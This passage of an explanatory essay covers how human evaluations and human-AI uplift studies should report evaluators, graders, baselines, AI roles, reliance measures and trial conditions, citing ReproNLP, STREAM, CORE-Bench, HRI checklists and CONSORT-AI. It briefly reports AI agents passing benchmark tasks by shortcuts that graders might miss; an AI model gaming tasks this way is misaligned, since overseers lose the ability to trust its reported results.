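From these, the team chose six experiments to repeat, and found flaws in five of them during preparation. A partner laboratory then found a flaw in the sixth, according to *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, a blog post by Reiter, one of the project's researchers. The problems included faulty randomisation and published results that did not match the data. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) also mentions code that loaded the wrong system's output for people to evaluate.

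Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. However, they came from authors who had answered the emails and kept their files, and Reiter thinks it plausible that these authors take more care than those who did not reply. The flaws were mistakes in how the experiments were conducted and analysed, and they were found only because someone had the details.

Under its new plan, the team would correct and standardise each experiment, then have two laboratories run the same version. The team also stopped trying to recover every detail of the originals. Where something remained unclear, the laboratories agreed on a sensible solution and both used it.

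### What the reproductions have found since

One early reproduction shows how much can depend on who the evaluators are. The original study tested software that highlights passages a machine translation has left out, and two German speakers in Zurich judged whether the highlighted passages were real omissions. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, gave the same translations, instructions and interface to two other German speakers, recruited through universities in Bielefeld and Munich. One of the new evaluators studied public health, while the original two worked in NLP. The new pair earned about €18 an hour, compared with roughly $30 in the original study.

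The first pair judged 36.3% of the highlighted passages to be real omissions, compared with only 14.2% for the second pair. Much of the gap came from trivial omissions. The first pair classified 107 passages as translation errors that left out something unimportant, while the second pair classified seven that way and more often called such translations correct. If only omissions of important information counted, the figures would be about 19% and 13%.

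Each side had only two people, so nobody can tell whether dialect, training, pay or personal habit made the difference. Still, readers can see from the details that the 36.3% depends partly on who the two annotators were and how they treated trivial omissions. The reproduction did find the same broad pattern of strengths and weaknesses in the software. It depended on the original authors, who had kept a working copy of annotation software that Plátek and colleagues could no longer install from public sources.

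In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations from three years. They measure how much the scores in each set vary relative to their average, and treat values up to about 10 as good and above about 30 as poor. All but one of the sets with at least seven evaluators had values below 23, and the exception was 85. Sets with fewer evaluators ranged from 3 to 150.

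Difficult judgements also tended to be hard to reproduce. In one experiment, two people checked definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. They agreed that 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's contained an error. When two new people did the same task, the figures were 57% and 54%, so the first system's large advantage disappeared.

These are patterns across existing studies and may have other causes. For example, researchers who recruit many evaluators may also set them easier tasks. But the number of evaluators seems to matter, and half of the 116 papers did not report it clearly.

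The project's main practical tool is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form for recording how people evaluated a system's output. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the latest version and has five sections, which cover the paper and its resources; the systems under test; the sample of outputs, the evaluators and the design; the qualities judged; and ethics.

HEDS 3.0 replaces the single question in earlier versions about what kind of evaluators took part with four: whether they were experts in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the authors already knew them, and whether any of them were authors. A team could answer the old question with "ten paid volunteers" and not mention that all ten were colleagues. To hide that now, it would have to leave a question blank or answer falsely.

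Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment as part of a public plan, and updating it afterwards if, say, the number of evaluators changes. The finished form can go in the paper's appendix, and another laboratory can use it as a specification for repeating the study. The form takes time to fill in, especially the first time. It is designed for evaluations of language software, so a team studying engineers at work would need to add roles, such as the experimenters who run the sessions.

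### Graders

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has three criteria for human graders. For half credit on all three, a developer must give the graders' qualifications and affiliations, outline their instructions, and state whether they graded blind and whether they largely agreed. For full credit, it must also report how many graders there were, how it recruited them, how many graded each answer, how they settled disagreements, and a statistic for their agreement.

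The rule for handling disagreements between graders can change the score. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They discuss any answer they disagree on and exclude it if they still cannot agree, which removes 7% of the responses. If a model got 50% of the remaining responses right, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%, depending on the disputed ones. Disputed answers are likely to be unusual, so a reader should not assume that they would split evenly.

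In the invented study, the graders would need to grade each set of notes without knowing which condition it came from. Phrases borrowed from the agent's explanations could reveal the condition, so the report should state whether anyone removed such clues or asked the graders afterwards to guess the condition.

### What "above expert level" can mean

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, but only if they know who took the test. "Expert" could mean a biology graduate, a professor of virology or someone with ten years of hands-on laboratory work, and these people might get very different scores on the same test.

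For a human baseline, STREAM requires a report to state the number of participants, their specific qualifications, their results, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also describe how the developer recruited and motivated them, how long they typically spent on a question, and how uncertain the results are. It must mention any important differences between the participants' test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of specialists.

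The fictional examples in STREAM show why these details matter. Fifteen people with doctorates in four biological fields average 62% on a test. The fictional model from the previous section scores 63.7% in its most favourable set-up. A headline could truthfully put the model "above the expert average", but its lead of 1.7 points could easily be chance, because the experts' 95% confidence interval runs from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, their speciality, and 58.3% on questions about delivery, so the relevant experts may well be ahead of the model on part of the test. The model's score also comes from the best of five answers, and the example does not mention the experts having more than one attempt.

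Motivation and working conditions also affect people's scores. The fictional experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. They have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI assistants. Unpaid volunteers who rushed through the same test in an evening would probably do worse, which would make the model look more capable by comparison. That helps a developer promoting a product, but in a safety assessment it can make the model look more dangerous than it is.

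A report should describe red-teamers in a similar way. STREAM is not meant to cover red-team exercises in full, but its sample text on safeguards includes the useful detail that an internal team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks trying to get around them, the equivalent of one person working full time. But a specialist who has broken into similar systems before may achieve more in a day than a beginner does in 240 hours.

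### When the participants are also the authors

Overlapping roles are common in small studies, and a recent human uplift study is a good example of how to report them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent helps people rerun the code behind published research and reproduce its results. The experiment accompanied their work on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives AI agents similar tasks.

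Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, five alone and five with OpenAI's Codex CLI agent running GPT-5.4, in random order. The team estimates that sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

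All five participants co-wrote the paper. They also chose the 20 papers and the result to reproduce from each, and after each session with the agent they judged where it had been useful. They could have picked papers that suited the agent, and they could have worked differently in the two conditions because they knew what the study was about.

To address the first risk, the team gave each selector a random set of papers in random order, to accept or reject one by one under written criteria. Nobody attempted a paper they had seen during selection. For the social science papers, the selector knew whether earlier researchers had reproduced the results perfectly, but the participant did not. These rules prevent participants from starting with inside knowledge, but the selectors may still have shared a preference for papers that suit an agent.

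The second risk is harder to remove because participants know whether they have an AI agent. Nadgir and colleagues list as limitations that the participants were co-authors and that demand effects were possible. They published detailed terminal logs of both kinds of session, so outsiders can check whether participants paused for long periods or gave up early in the solo sessions. The logs can't show how hard someone was thinking, or whether a person with no stake in the result would have been just as slow. Half-hearted work alone probably can't explain a twofold difference, but the exact figure of 2.11 is less certain than its small standard error suggests.

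The paper could have described its participants only as five people with master's degrees in data science and experience with such tasks. That description would have been accurate, but most readers would have wrongly assumed that the participants were outsiders.

### Ties to developers

The acknowledgements in the same paper mention computing credit from OpenAI, which made both the agent and the model that the participants used. Several foundations and Princeton programmes also supported the work, and nothing suggests that the credit affected the result. But the credit is not listed among the limitations, so a reader who looks only there for possible bias will miss it. Disclosing it next to the description of the agent would make the connection obvious.

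A tester may have financial or other ties to the developer, such as holding its shares, hoping for a job there, or depending on it for early access to the next model. An organisation that loses such access after an unwelcome finding may lose much of its work, even if the developer never paid it. The report should also state whether the developer could read the results before publication, ask for changes or prevent their release.

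STREAM partly addresses this question. It requires a report to give the affiliations of human graders and, when a developer and an outside body built a benchmark together, to state exactly what the developer did. The developer's role matters because writing the questions gives it much more influence over the result than paying for the website.

Ordinary pay alone is not a conflict of interest. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the graders are paid but have no other continuing ties. They would have a conflict if their next contract depended on a reassuring result. Disclosing the conflict wouldn't remove the bias, but readers could then see which findings most need independent confirmation.

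### Why contribution statements are not enough

Many journals ask for a statement of what each author contributed, often using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Its 14 roles include conceptualization, methodology, software, formal analysis, funding acquisition and two kinds of writing. It is meant to credit people for their share of a paper, which an ordinary list of authors does badly.

CRediT was not designed to describe an experiment, and its "investigation" role covers both performing experiments and collecting data. In the invented study, an author with this role might have read out the instructions, graded the notes or secretly typed the agent's explanations. In the CORE-Bench study, the role would fit both the five author-participants and a colleague who only supervised their sessions. Contribution statements also usually cover only authors, so they leave out hired graders and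 most participants.

The methods section therefore needs a second account, organised by task. For the invented study, it might read: "The first author planted the faults and wrote the answer key. The second author wrote the prompt for the explanations without seeing the key. Two hired graders scored all the notes without knowing the condition. The first author analysed the scores." Unlike CRediT labels, this account shows that the prompt writer could not have steered the explanations towards the faults, and that the person who planted the faults also did the analysis.

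### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now fill several of the roles in the table, and researchers rarely say so. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, about 2.5% of which contained a statement on AI use. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used AI for some part of their research. The two figures come from different groups, so the gap between them does not measure how many researchers conceal their AI use, but it is too wide for disclosure to be routine.

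Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why authors may not fully disclose their use of AI. Publishers' policies require disclosure but offer little guidance on what to write. People who admit to using AI risk seeming less competent. Authors may also forget what the AI did. In one experiment the paper cites, people who had written with AI help were often wrong a week later about which ideas and sentences were their own.

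DAISY is an online form that asks authors how they used AI at each stage and turns the answers into a statement. In a test with 31 authors, statements written with the form met more criteria for completeness than those written without it. They averaged only 127 characters (about 20 words) longer, and the authors felt no less comfortable with them. The test did not establish whether the statements were accurate. A log that the team keeps during the study is safer than a form that it fills in at the end, when it may have forgotten details.

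A general statement of AI use is also too vague when an AI system handles the data. The report should give the same kinds of facts as it would for a person in that role, with the exact model and settings in place of qualifications, the prompt in place of instructions, and what the system could read and change in place of what a grader could see. For example, an agent that can edit the file of scores could alter the data as well as analyse them. Readers also need to know who checked the work, how much of it they checked and how many errors they found.

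Nadgir and colleagues provide many of these facts for one part of their project. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, at stated levels of reasoning effort, to search the logs of AI agents for shortcuts and grading errors. People then inspected every task that the agents had failed and every task that the models had flagged. This guards well against false alarms but less well against missed problems, because if an agent passed a task by a shortcut and the models missed it, the procedure did not require a person to check that log. Manually checking some unflagged successes would give an estimate of how many problems the models missed. The models also examined logs from agents built on GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which may have biased their judgments.

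The 2025 ReproNLP overview describes a different use of language models. When a repeated evaluation contradicted the original, the organisers had models do the same task to see which result they supported. They used as many models as there had been human evaluators for each item and kept the original instructions almost unchanged. For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25% of the first system's output and 85% of the second's, much closer to the original pair of evaluators' results than to the new pair's. Belz and colleagues caution that the new pair's work was not necessarily poor, since those two people may have been unusual. The models may also make the same mistakes as each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

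If the organisers could not extract a model's answer to an item, they assigned one at random. Suppose this happened for one item in ten on a yes-or-no task, and the model answered "yes" to 85% of the others. The reported share of "yes" answers would fall to about 81.5%, because only about half the random answers would be "yes". The rule is harmless if such cases are rare, so a report that uses it should state how many there were.

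None of these documents was written mainly for an agent that runs a whole study, from recruiting participants to analysing the results. The complete log matters even more for such an agent, because the agent may make hundreds of small decisions that no person considered. It might drop a participant whose file failed to load, or try ten analyses and keep the last. If an agent analysed the invented study, one of the researchers would have only 48 scores to verify and could recalculate both means in a few minutes. The report should name whoever did this check.

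## What must a report say about how people worked with the AI?

In the invented study, the 24 engineers checked code changes either with the agent's explanations or without them. Another team could follow that description exactly and still run a very different experiment. That team might show the explanation only when an engineer clicks a button, allow two minutes per change instead of ten, or use an agent whose explanations are wrong half the time.

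### What makes up a condition

A report should first describe how each condition divides the work between the person and the AI. In the invented study, the agent writes the code and explains it, and the engineer looks for faults. In other studies, the AI proposes a decision for a person to approve, or acts alone while a person watches. The report should also state what participants could override and what happened if they did nothing. An engineer whose agent must wait for approval has a different job from one whose agent merges its code after ten minutes unless somebody objects.

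Readers also need to know what the AI's errors were like and how often it made them on the study's tasks, because its benchmark score may be a poor guide to that rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. Readers could not see this difference if the report gave only the number of planted errors.

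A report should also state how often the material contained faults. If half the code changes in a study contain a fault, participants soon learn to expect one. An engineer who sees one faulty change in fifty at work may check much less carefully.

Participants can learn about the AI from instructions, practice or feedback. Ten practice tasks with the right answers shown afterwards give people a rough idea of the AI's accuracy, even if nobody tells them the figure. The report should therefore describe the training, not just mention it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that simple practice does not cure complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people make mistakes because they follow an imperfect decision aid.

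The easiest way to report the interface is to include a screenshot of each condition. Screenshots can show whether an explanation appeared beside the code or behind a button, and whether the AI displayed a confidence score. The text has to state the time limit and what else participants had to do, because screenshots can't show these.

### Three details that can change the result

A report must say whether participants knew the AI's error rate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, depending on the group, and the researchers told about half the participants how often it was right.

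People switched to the AI's guess on 24% of transcripts when they did not know its accuracy and 18% when they did. With the worst AI, people who did not know its accuracy became significantly less accurate than they had been on their own, while those who knew avoided the drop. The best AI improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how accurate it was. Researchers who tested only the worst AI could therefore report that AI advice does harm or that it does none, depending on whether the instructions included a sentence stating the AI's accuracy.

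The comparison between better and worse AIs is less reliable because each group had different transcripts. People's own first guesses were right 28% of the time on the worst AI's transcripts, and 41% and 37% of the time on the other two sets. This difference in transcripts does not affect the finding about disclosure, because participants who knew the AI's accuracy had the same transcripts as those who did not.

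People can also learn an error rate by watching. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At the success rates they had seen, each chance was worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, so bids fell much less than the tool's apparent value. Participants had to write their own prompts, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in bids.

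A report must say what other tasks participants had while they worked with the AI. In a 1993 study of automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared a system whose reliability stayed constant with one whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant system, apparently because its consistency had made them complacent. But when monitoring the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A study of AI oversight could miss such an effect if participants watch one agent in a quiet room, while overseers at work watch several and answer messages in between.

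**Time pressure.** The pathology experiment *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured how closely people followed AI advice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants under time pressure also relied more on AI advice, and they became worse at telling good advice from bad.

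The effect of time pressure on how much people rely on AI advice can depend on when the pressure is applied. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier work that shortened either the time people had to make a first decision or the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Less time for the first decision did not consistently change how much they relied on the advice. Less time to revise usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because keeping a first answer is quicker. A methods section should therefore give the number of seconds allowed for each step, rather than say only that people worked "under time pressure".

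### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Studies of people and AI often report results about "trust", but the word covers at least three different measurements.

Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) had participants rate statements such as "I trust the AI's predictions" from 1 to 7. Separate sets of statements covered the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability, since a person could trust one and doubt another.

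Reliance is the behaviour of taking the AI's advice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) measured how often participants adopted the AI's prediction and how often their final answer agreed with it, but called both measures of trust. Someone who compared its results with those of a questionnaire study would be comparing actions with opinions. These can easily differ, as when an employee distrusts a system but has no time to do the work without it.

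Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but accuracy alone cannot show whether people used the advice well.

Suppose another invented engineer judges whether each of 100 code changes is fit to use, sees an AI's verdict on it, and then makes a final decision:

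| First decision | AI's verdict | Code changes | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The engineer's final accuracy is 75%. The AI is also right 75% of the time, so a colleague who accepted every verdict without reading the code would get the same score.

Two newer measures distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The colleague would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

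Older measures of over-reliance count how often the final decision matches wrong advice. The engineer's did so 13 times out of 25, or 52%. But in ten of those cases, the engineer had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's verdict. Of the 15 times the engineer was right at first, the engineer switched to the AI's wrong answer three times, or 20%. A paper could report either percentage as the rate of over-reliance.

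The newer measures leave out the 55 changes on which the engineer and the AI agreed from the start, so relative self-reliance depends on only 15 decisions here and would vary a lot by chance. They also require participants to decide once before they see the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments. That first decision is part of the experimental condition, since people who have committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away. Raees and Papangelis also note that seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of a real one.

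For trust, a report needs the exact wording of the questions, the scale, when participants answered, and what they were rating. For reliance, it must state whether participants decided before seeing the advice, what counted as following it, and out of how many cases. The 24% switch rate in the game-show experiment is a share of all transcripts, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed. If they had disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, the switch rate among disagreements would be 40%. For appropriate reliance, a table like the one above is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate all the competing measures from it. The report must also explain how the researchers knew which answers were right.

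People can notice an AI's error without revising their own answer. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, so they could often tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%). Revisions alone might suggest that the experts hardly noticed the errors, but someone who spots an AI's mistake often has no reason to change their own answer.

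### How often the details are missing

Some of the clearest counts of missing details come from human-robot interaction. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) examined 325 studies from 2020 to 2022. About 43% did not report how long the child interacted with the robot, and 7% did not report the number of sessions. Where papers did give a length, it was not always clear whether it included the introduction and the questionnaires. About 40% of the papers gave no details of the materials.

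Only 2% of the studies left out the model of robot, but about a fifth did not report who or what controlled it. The most common control method reported was a hidden human operator, in 24% of all studies, so readers can't assume that a robot acted by itself when a paper doesn't say how it was controlled. The reviewers read only the main text of each paper, and some of the missing details may be in supplementary files. Their checklist, *Checklist to systematically report user studies with robots* (2023), includes what the room looked like and who was in it.

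Reports also often omit the AI's failures. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) reviewed research on AI tools for people with disabilities. Among papers that tested a tool with people, 44.4% gave examples of its failures, compared with 13.7% of the others. Tests with people may expose more failures, or careful researchers may be more likely both to run such tests and to report failures. Research on AI explanations, the subject of the invented study, has similar gaps. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of that research, describes unclear procedures and unspecified measures but doesn't count them in the same way.

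### RUSH and other lists for human-robot studies

RUSH, short for Reporting User Studies in Human-Robot Interaction, appeared in 2026. According to *The RUSH Checklist*, a panel of nine experts from several disciplines drew up 116 candidate items from the literature. Another 34 experts from more than 12 countries then rated each item's importance and commented on it in two anonymous online rounds. They reached the 70% agreement needed for consensus on 106 items in nine domains. The checklist covers areas including study design, ethics, data collection and analysis, according to *Award winning research advancing human robot interaction standards* (2026), a news item from RC Trust, a research centre whose professor co-wrote the checklist.

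The final list is only ten items shorter than the first draft. When experts rate items one at a time, almost every detail can seem important, and nobody has to weigh it against the effort of reporting 105 others. But RUSH separates essential items from those that depend on context, which should shorten the list for any one study. The invented study has no robot, but much of the checklist should still apply because it covers people working with a machine.

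A working group at IEEE, the engineering association, has been preparing a broader document, P3108, since late 2021. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2023) includes a draft of the document's reporting form, which researchers are meant to attach to their papers as an appendix. The form has fields for how the researchers controlled the system, how participants interacted with it, the order of conditions in each group, the length of each trial and the time between trials. For each subjective measure, such as trust, researchers must list the questions and explain any changes to an existing scale.

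The group later put the form online and added questions about instructions, deception and remarks that might have primed participants. In *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues had nine researchers whose papers had won or been nominated for awards fill it in. Three somewhat agreed that it was too detailed, four disagreed and two were neutral. Seven thought a mandatory form would benefit the research community. The nine came from a list of 42 papers, and researchers who dislike forms were probably less likely to volunteer.

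P3108 also covers how to design and run a study, not just how to report one. In May 2026, *Call for Reviewers* (Bagchi, 2026) was still seeking comments on a draft of 65 to 70 pages, which the group planned to submit to IEEE that year. Bagchi, who chairs the group, and Zhao Han both helped write RUSH and the 2023 draft. If the two lists agree, that will therefore not be fully independent evidence that their items are the right ones.

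The third document, *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026), covers robots that contain a language model. It was developed from a workshop with more than 30 participants, without a Delphi vote. Like GUIDE-LLM, it covers the model's version, prompts and dates of use. Its most useful addition is a requirement to explain where the model sits in the larger system, what goes into it, and how the researchers change its output before anyone else uses it. In the sample text, a person speaks to a robot, a speech recogniser turns the words into text, a language model turns the text into a logical formula, and another program interprets the formula. If the robot fetches the wrong box, any of these steps could be at fault. A participant sees only the robot's mistake, and a paper that mentions only the language model would encourage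 readers to blame the model.

The guidelines also cover what engineers, users, buyers and regulators need to know, which goes well beyond a methods section. A team can use them to describe the machine in detail, but would still need something like RUSH or the P3108 form to describe the experiment.

### Medicine, driving, aviation and oversight

Medical researchers have two guidelines for studies in which clinicians use AI. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT, applies to randomised trials. According to *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), it says a report should describe the system's intended use and setting, how people handled its inputs and outputs, the expertise users needed, and how they interacted with the AI. The guideline also covers poor-quality input data and the system's errors, and authors who did not analyse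 those errors must explain why.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) covers an earlier stage, when a small number of clinicians first try a system in real care, and it covers human factors in more detail. Authors should describe how they prepared users, how and at what point in the work the system displayed its output, and who made the final decision. In the results, they should report how often users departed from the system's recommendations and why, any significant errors and their consequences, and how users improved with experience. Much of this would suit the invented study well, apart from the clinical vocabulary.

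Publishing a guideline does not guarantee full reporting. Woolley and colleagues cite a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare, none of which met every CONSORT-AI item. Many had not analysed the system's errors. Some of the trials came out before the guideline, so they could not have followed it.

Woolley and colleagues also had two people and six language models classify 15 trials using the trials' entries in a public register. The classifiers agreed least on whether a person supervised the AI's actions and whether clinicians made their own judgement before seeing its output. Register entries are shorter than papers, and some of the papers may answer both questions. But a description such as "doctors used AI" leaves out whether the doctors or the AI judged the case first.

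Two standards in driving research cover parts of what a report must say, though neither is a checklist for reporting a whole experiment. Both come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. J3016 defines six levels of driving automation by what the car does and what it leaves to the driver. J2944 defines measures of driving performance so that different laboratories can calculate them the same way.

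Researchers who study pilots or people who oversee AI agents can borrow most of what they need from the robot and medical lists. They should take particular care to report how rare failures were and what other tasks participants had, given what Parasuraman and colleagues found. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes mixed evidence on whether people can oversee AI systems well and proposes conditions for effective oversight. It is not a reporting standard, but it explains why the phrase "with human oversight" is so uninformative, because the phrase could describe an engineer who approves every action or one who glances at a log once a day.

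### The invented study, rewritten

The methods of the invented study could describe its two conditions like this, next to the earlier entries on the model and on who did what:

> Each of the 24 engineers worked in two sessions a week apart, one with explanations and one without. We used two sets of 40 code changes. In each set, 20 contained one planted fault and 20 contained none. Half the engineers began with explanations, and within each half, six had explanations for set A and six for set B. We planted the faults before the model wrote its explanations. In each set, six explanations described the code wrongly, four of them for faulty changes. The screen showed one change at a time. In the session with explanations, the explanation appeared beside the code from the start (the appendix has screenshots). We asked the engineers to find every fault and write a one-sentence note on each. They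 had two hours per session, no other tasks, and could return to earlier changes. They could ignore the explanations but could not question the agent, run the code or use other AI tools. Before the first session, they practised on four changes, two with explanations, and saw the correct answers. We gave no further feedback until both sessions were over. We did not tell them how many changes were faulty or how often the explanations were wrong. The score is the percentage of the 20 planted faults that an engineer's notes identified. We report false alarms separately.

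Readers can now work out that the six-point gain means 1.2 more faults found out of 20. They can also see that half the changes were faulty, so the engineers had more reason to stay alert than they would at work. Because the engineers saw the explanations together with the code, they made no first decisions to compare with their final ones. The study can therefore test whether explanations helped overall, but not how often a wrong explanation led an engineer to dismiss a fault they had already spotted.

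## What more must a randomised trial of AI assistance report?

A human uplift study usually assigns AI access at random, so the people with and without it should be similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else. A difference in their results that is too large for chance should therefore be due to the AI. The report must also explain what "the AI" was, which is more difficult than it may seem.

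"Access to AI" is harder to specify than a drug dose, because it can mean one model or several, in particular versions, behind a particular interface, with or without safeguards. The people who get it may have had some training or none, and may use it all day or ignore it. In the invented study of 24 engineers, the model wrote the explanations in advance, so everyone saw the same text. If the engineers had chatted freely with the model, each would have received a different treatment.

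Existing checklists only partly cover randomised trials of AI assistance. STREAM excludes randomised trials. CONSORT-AI covers them but, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, assumes a medical setting and an AI system that does not change.

### What practitioners find difficult

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, out of 53 approached, who had run uplift studies or were running one. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which nine were published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published for commercial or security reasons. All but one were randomised trials. Sample sizes ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

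The interviews yielded nine challenges and nine types of remedy, which do not match up one to one. The table gives a main remedy for each challenge.

| Challenge | What can go wrong | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The tasks cover only some of the ways to reach the real-world goal | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Control conditions | Readers can't tell what the AI is better or worse than | Conventions for choosing and describing the comparison |
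| Recruitment | The people of interest are unavailable or too expensive | Studying products that companies release to some users first |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and the public's skill grows | Measuring skill, training participants, balancing the groups |
| Intervention fidelity | The AI changes during the study | Fixed, numbered versions of the model |
| Interference | The comparison group uses AI or picks up tips from those who have it | Separate rooms, blocked websites, monitoring |
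| Expectancy effects | Participants behave differently because they know they have AI | Analysis after the study, graders who don't know the condition |
| Documentation | Readers can't tell what the researchers did | Different levels of detail for different audiences |
| Interpretation over time | Readers apply the result to later models and more skilled users | An explicit reference point for each comparison |

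Intervention fidelity is how closely the treatment participants received matches the treatment the study specified. Paskov and colleagues rate it as the only one of the nine challenges with little or no precedent in other kinds of trial. Unlike a pill, a model, its safety filters or its tools can change after the trial starts. One interviewee's team had planned a study around public models that could run code and install software. The models later began to refuse more requests, and the team could not get the earlier versions back.

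The effect of changing the model during a trial depends on who receives the new one. If the whole AI group switches on the same day, the comparison with the other group is still fair, but the result combines the effects of two models. Suppose the old model raises the success rate by 4 percentage points and the new one by 16, and participants spend half the trial with each. The trial might report a gain of about 10 points, which is wrong for both models. If only some participants get the new model, differences between models are also mixed up with differences between people. The risk is greatest in long trials, although these are also the most realistic.

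One interviewee complained that developers' model reports often omit more basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on a long planning exercise. Paskov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the field being young, as well as to commercial secrecy and security. A contract can protect the researchers' right to publish, but a team that depends on a developer for access may not be able to insist on one.

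### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns its five principles (the four kinds of validity, plus transparency) into 33 guidelines. Each guideline includes practical steps, a reason, the stage of research it applies to and the principles it serves. The guidelines start before the trial, with stating how the AI is supposed to help, and end with sharing the data afterwards.

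Under the guidelines, researchers should track AI use with logs or similar records and define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. They should measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups. They should also report separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts knew the group assignments.

Under another guideline, both groups should use the same interface, with the AI features switched off in one. This is right for a study of what the model adds. If the question is what a commercial product adds, the interface is part of the treatment, so a copy without the AI features would be a strange comparison. The report should state which question the team meant to answer.

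The paper acknowledges that some teams will find the full list demanding, but argues against shortening it because the guidelines depend on one another. This argument is stronger for running a trial than for reporting it, because a reader can use the model's version number even if the report leaves out how the graders worked.

### One trial, point by point

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thorough uplift studies so far. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five biology tasks. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so the trial found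 no significant benefit from AI on that measure.

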